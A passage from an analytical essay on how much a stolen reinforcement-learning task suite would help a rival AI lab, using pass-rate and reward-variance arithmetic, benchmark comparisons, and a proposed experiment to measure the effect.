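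Another problem is that old tests can make the gap between labs seem to close. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." A saturated benchmark can't separate the leaders from labs that have just reached the leaders' earlier level.

With these figures, the model gives dates for the task that the owner solved 30% of the time at the theft.

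| Capability lag | Units gained per year | Rival's pass rate at the theft | Months until the crossover | Months until the rival's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0.17 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 months | 9 | 0.04 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.09 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 months | 9 | 0.005 | 4 | 7 |

Faster progress makes the stolen task less useful to the rival on the first day, but its usefulness peaks sooner. At nine units a year, a lag of under seven months is a gap of five units, so the extreme case in the first table is plausible. In every row, a task that was hard for the owner at the time of the theft becomes more useful to the rival within about half a year. That is soon enough to matter to the owner, unless the rival has found equally good tasks by then.

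### Why an average can give the wrong answer

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and other models on tasks that it keeps out of training. The tasks come from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design. Ergo solved 65.4% of the software engineering tasks on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. On a set of much longer tasks, Ergo solved 20.5% and Opus 5.5 solved 60.1%.

With Opus 5.5 as the owner's model and Ergo as the rival's, the sum rule gives opposite answers for the two sets on the same day. It favours the rival on the first set, where the pass rates add up to more than 1, and the owner on the second, where they add up to less than 1. A real suite would contain both kinds of task, and a company-wide score would hide the difference.

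Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. Anyone who relied on those scores would have mixed up the owner and the rival.

Even within one set, the average isn't enough. If $m$ is the average pass rate over a set of tasks, the average reward variance is

$$m(1-m) - \operatorname{Var}(p),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ measures how much the pass rate varies from task to task. The average score therefore sets only a ceiling. Consider three invented suites of 100 tasks. In all of them the owner averages 85% and the rival 65%, close to the scores on Amazon's software set.

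| Suite | Owner's pass rates | Rival's pass rates | Owner's average variance | Rival's average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All tasks at 0.85 | All tasks at 0.65 | 0.128 | 0.228 |
| Mostly mastered by the owner | 80 at 1, 10 at 0.5, 10 at 0 | 40 at 1, 50 at 0.5, 10 at 0 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Split into easy and hard | 70 at 1, 30 at 0.5 | 60 at 1, 10 at 0.5, 30 at 0 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

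The rival gets five times as much signal as the owner from the second suite and a third as much from the last. Amazon's published averages fit all of these patterns equally well. Only pass rates for individual tasks, measured over several attempts each, would show which pattern is correct.

Pass rates probably vary widely across projects in the Remote Labor Index too. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but the mean was 28.9 because a few projects took over 100. Fable 5.2 may almost always complete some of the short projects and almost always fail some of the long ones. Its score of 41.3% is close to the ideal pass rate, but in that case it would overstate how much a policy could learn from the set.

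### No public case of training on a stolen suite

There is no public evidence that a lab has trained a model on a stolen suite. The closest case is the data leak at Mercor that Huxiu reported.

This silence is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. The rival would want to hide one, and the owner might never find out or might prefer not to admit it. Outsiders could also infer little from a sudden jump in a rival's scores, because Anthropic's own score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled from one version to the next.

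### An experiment that would settle it

A lab could answer the question without any theft, by treating weaker models as the rivals. It would need one suite with a known date, saved exactly as it was, and would proceed as follows:

1. Check the graders and remove impossible tasks, so that differences between models don't come from grading errors.
2. Choose models of several strengths, including the owner's policy from before and after it trained on the suite. Add some from other labs, because tasks may not be equally hard for models trained on different data.
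3. Have every model attempt each task at least 64 times, and use the pass rates to predict which model should gain most.
4. Train one copy of each model on the suite and another on the best tasks a rival could get without it. Give both copies the same computing.
5. Test both on new tasks from the same environments, on tasks from other environments in the same field, and on unrelated work. Nobody should have trained on any of these.
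6. Repeat each run with several random seeds.

The difference between the two copies is what the suite adds, and comparing that difference across models shows whom a theft would help most. The control in step 4 matters because almost any training might improve a weak model. If the weak models gain as much from free tasks as from the suite, stealing the suite would be pointless, even if its pass rates looked good.

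If old suites are most valuable to weaker labs, the gain should be largest for mid-strength models and small for the owner's latest policy. If hard tasks defeat weaker labs, the gain should shrink steadily as models get weaker. Giving the owner's policy an extra run with recycling and another with adaptive difficulty could test those two methods. If either restores most of the gain, the suite wore out more because of the owner's training method than because of the tasks.

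The held-out tests would have to be large. With 1,000 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is as large as many of the gains in the published experiments. Making several attempts per task and comparing the two copies task by task would both help.

Suitable models already exist. On Amazon's software set, eight open-weight models scored from 4.1% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) to 65.4% (Ergo). Running two copies of each would cost about $8 million before repeats, if each run cost $500,000, as Mercor's 1,800-task run did. Epoch AI also lists versions of Moonshot's Kimi from November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. Training each version on the same suite would show how the suite's value to one lab changed over five months, without anyone having to wait for new models.
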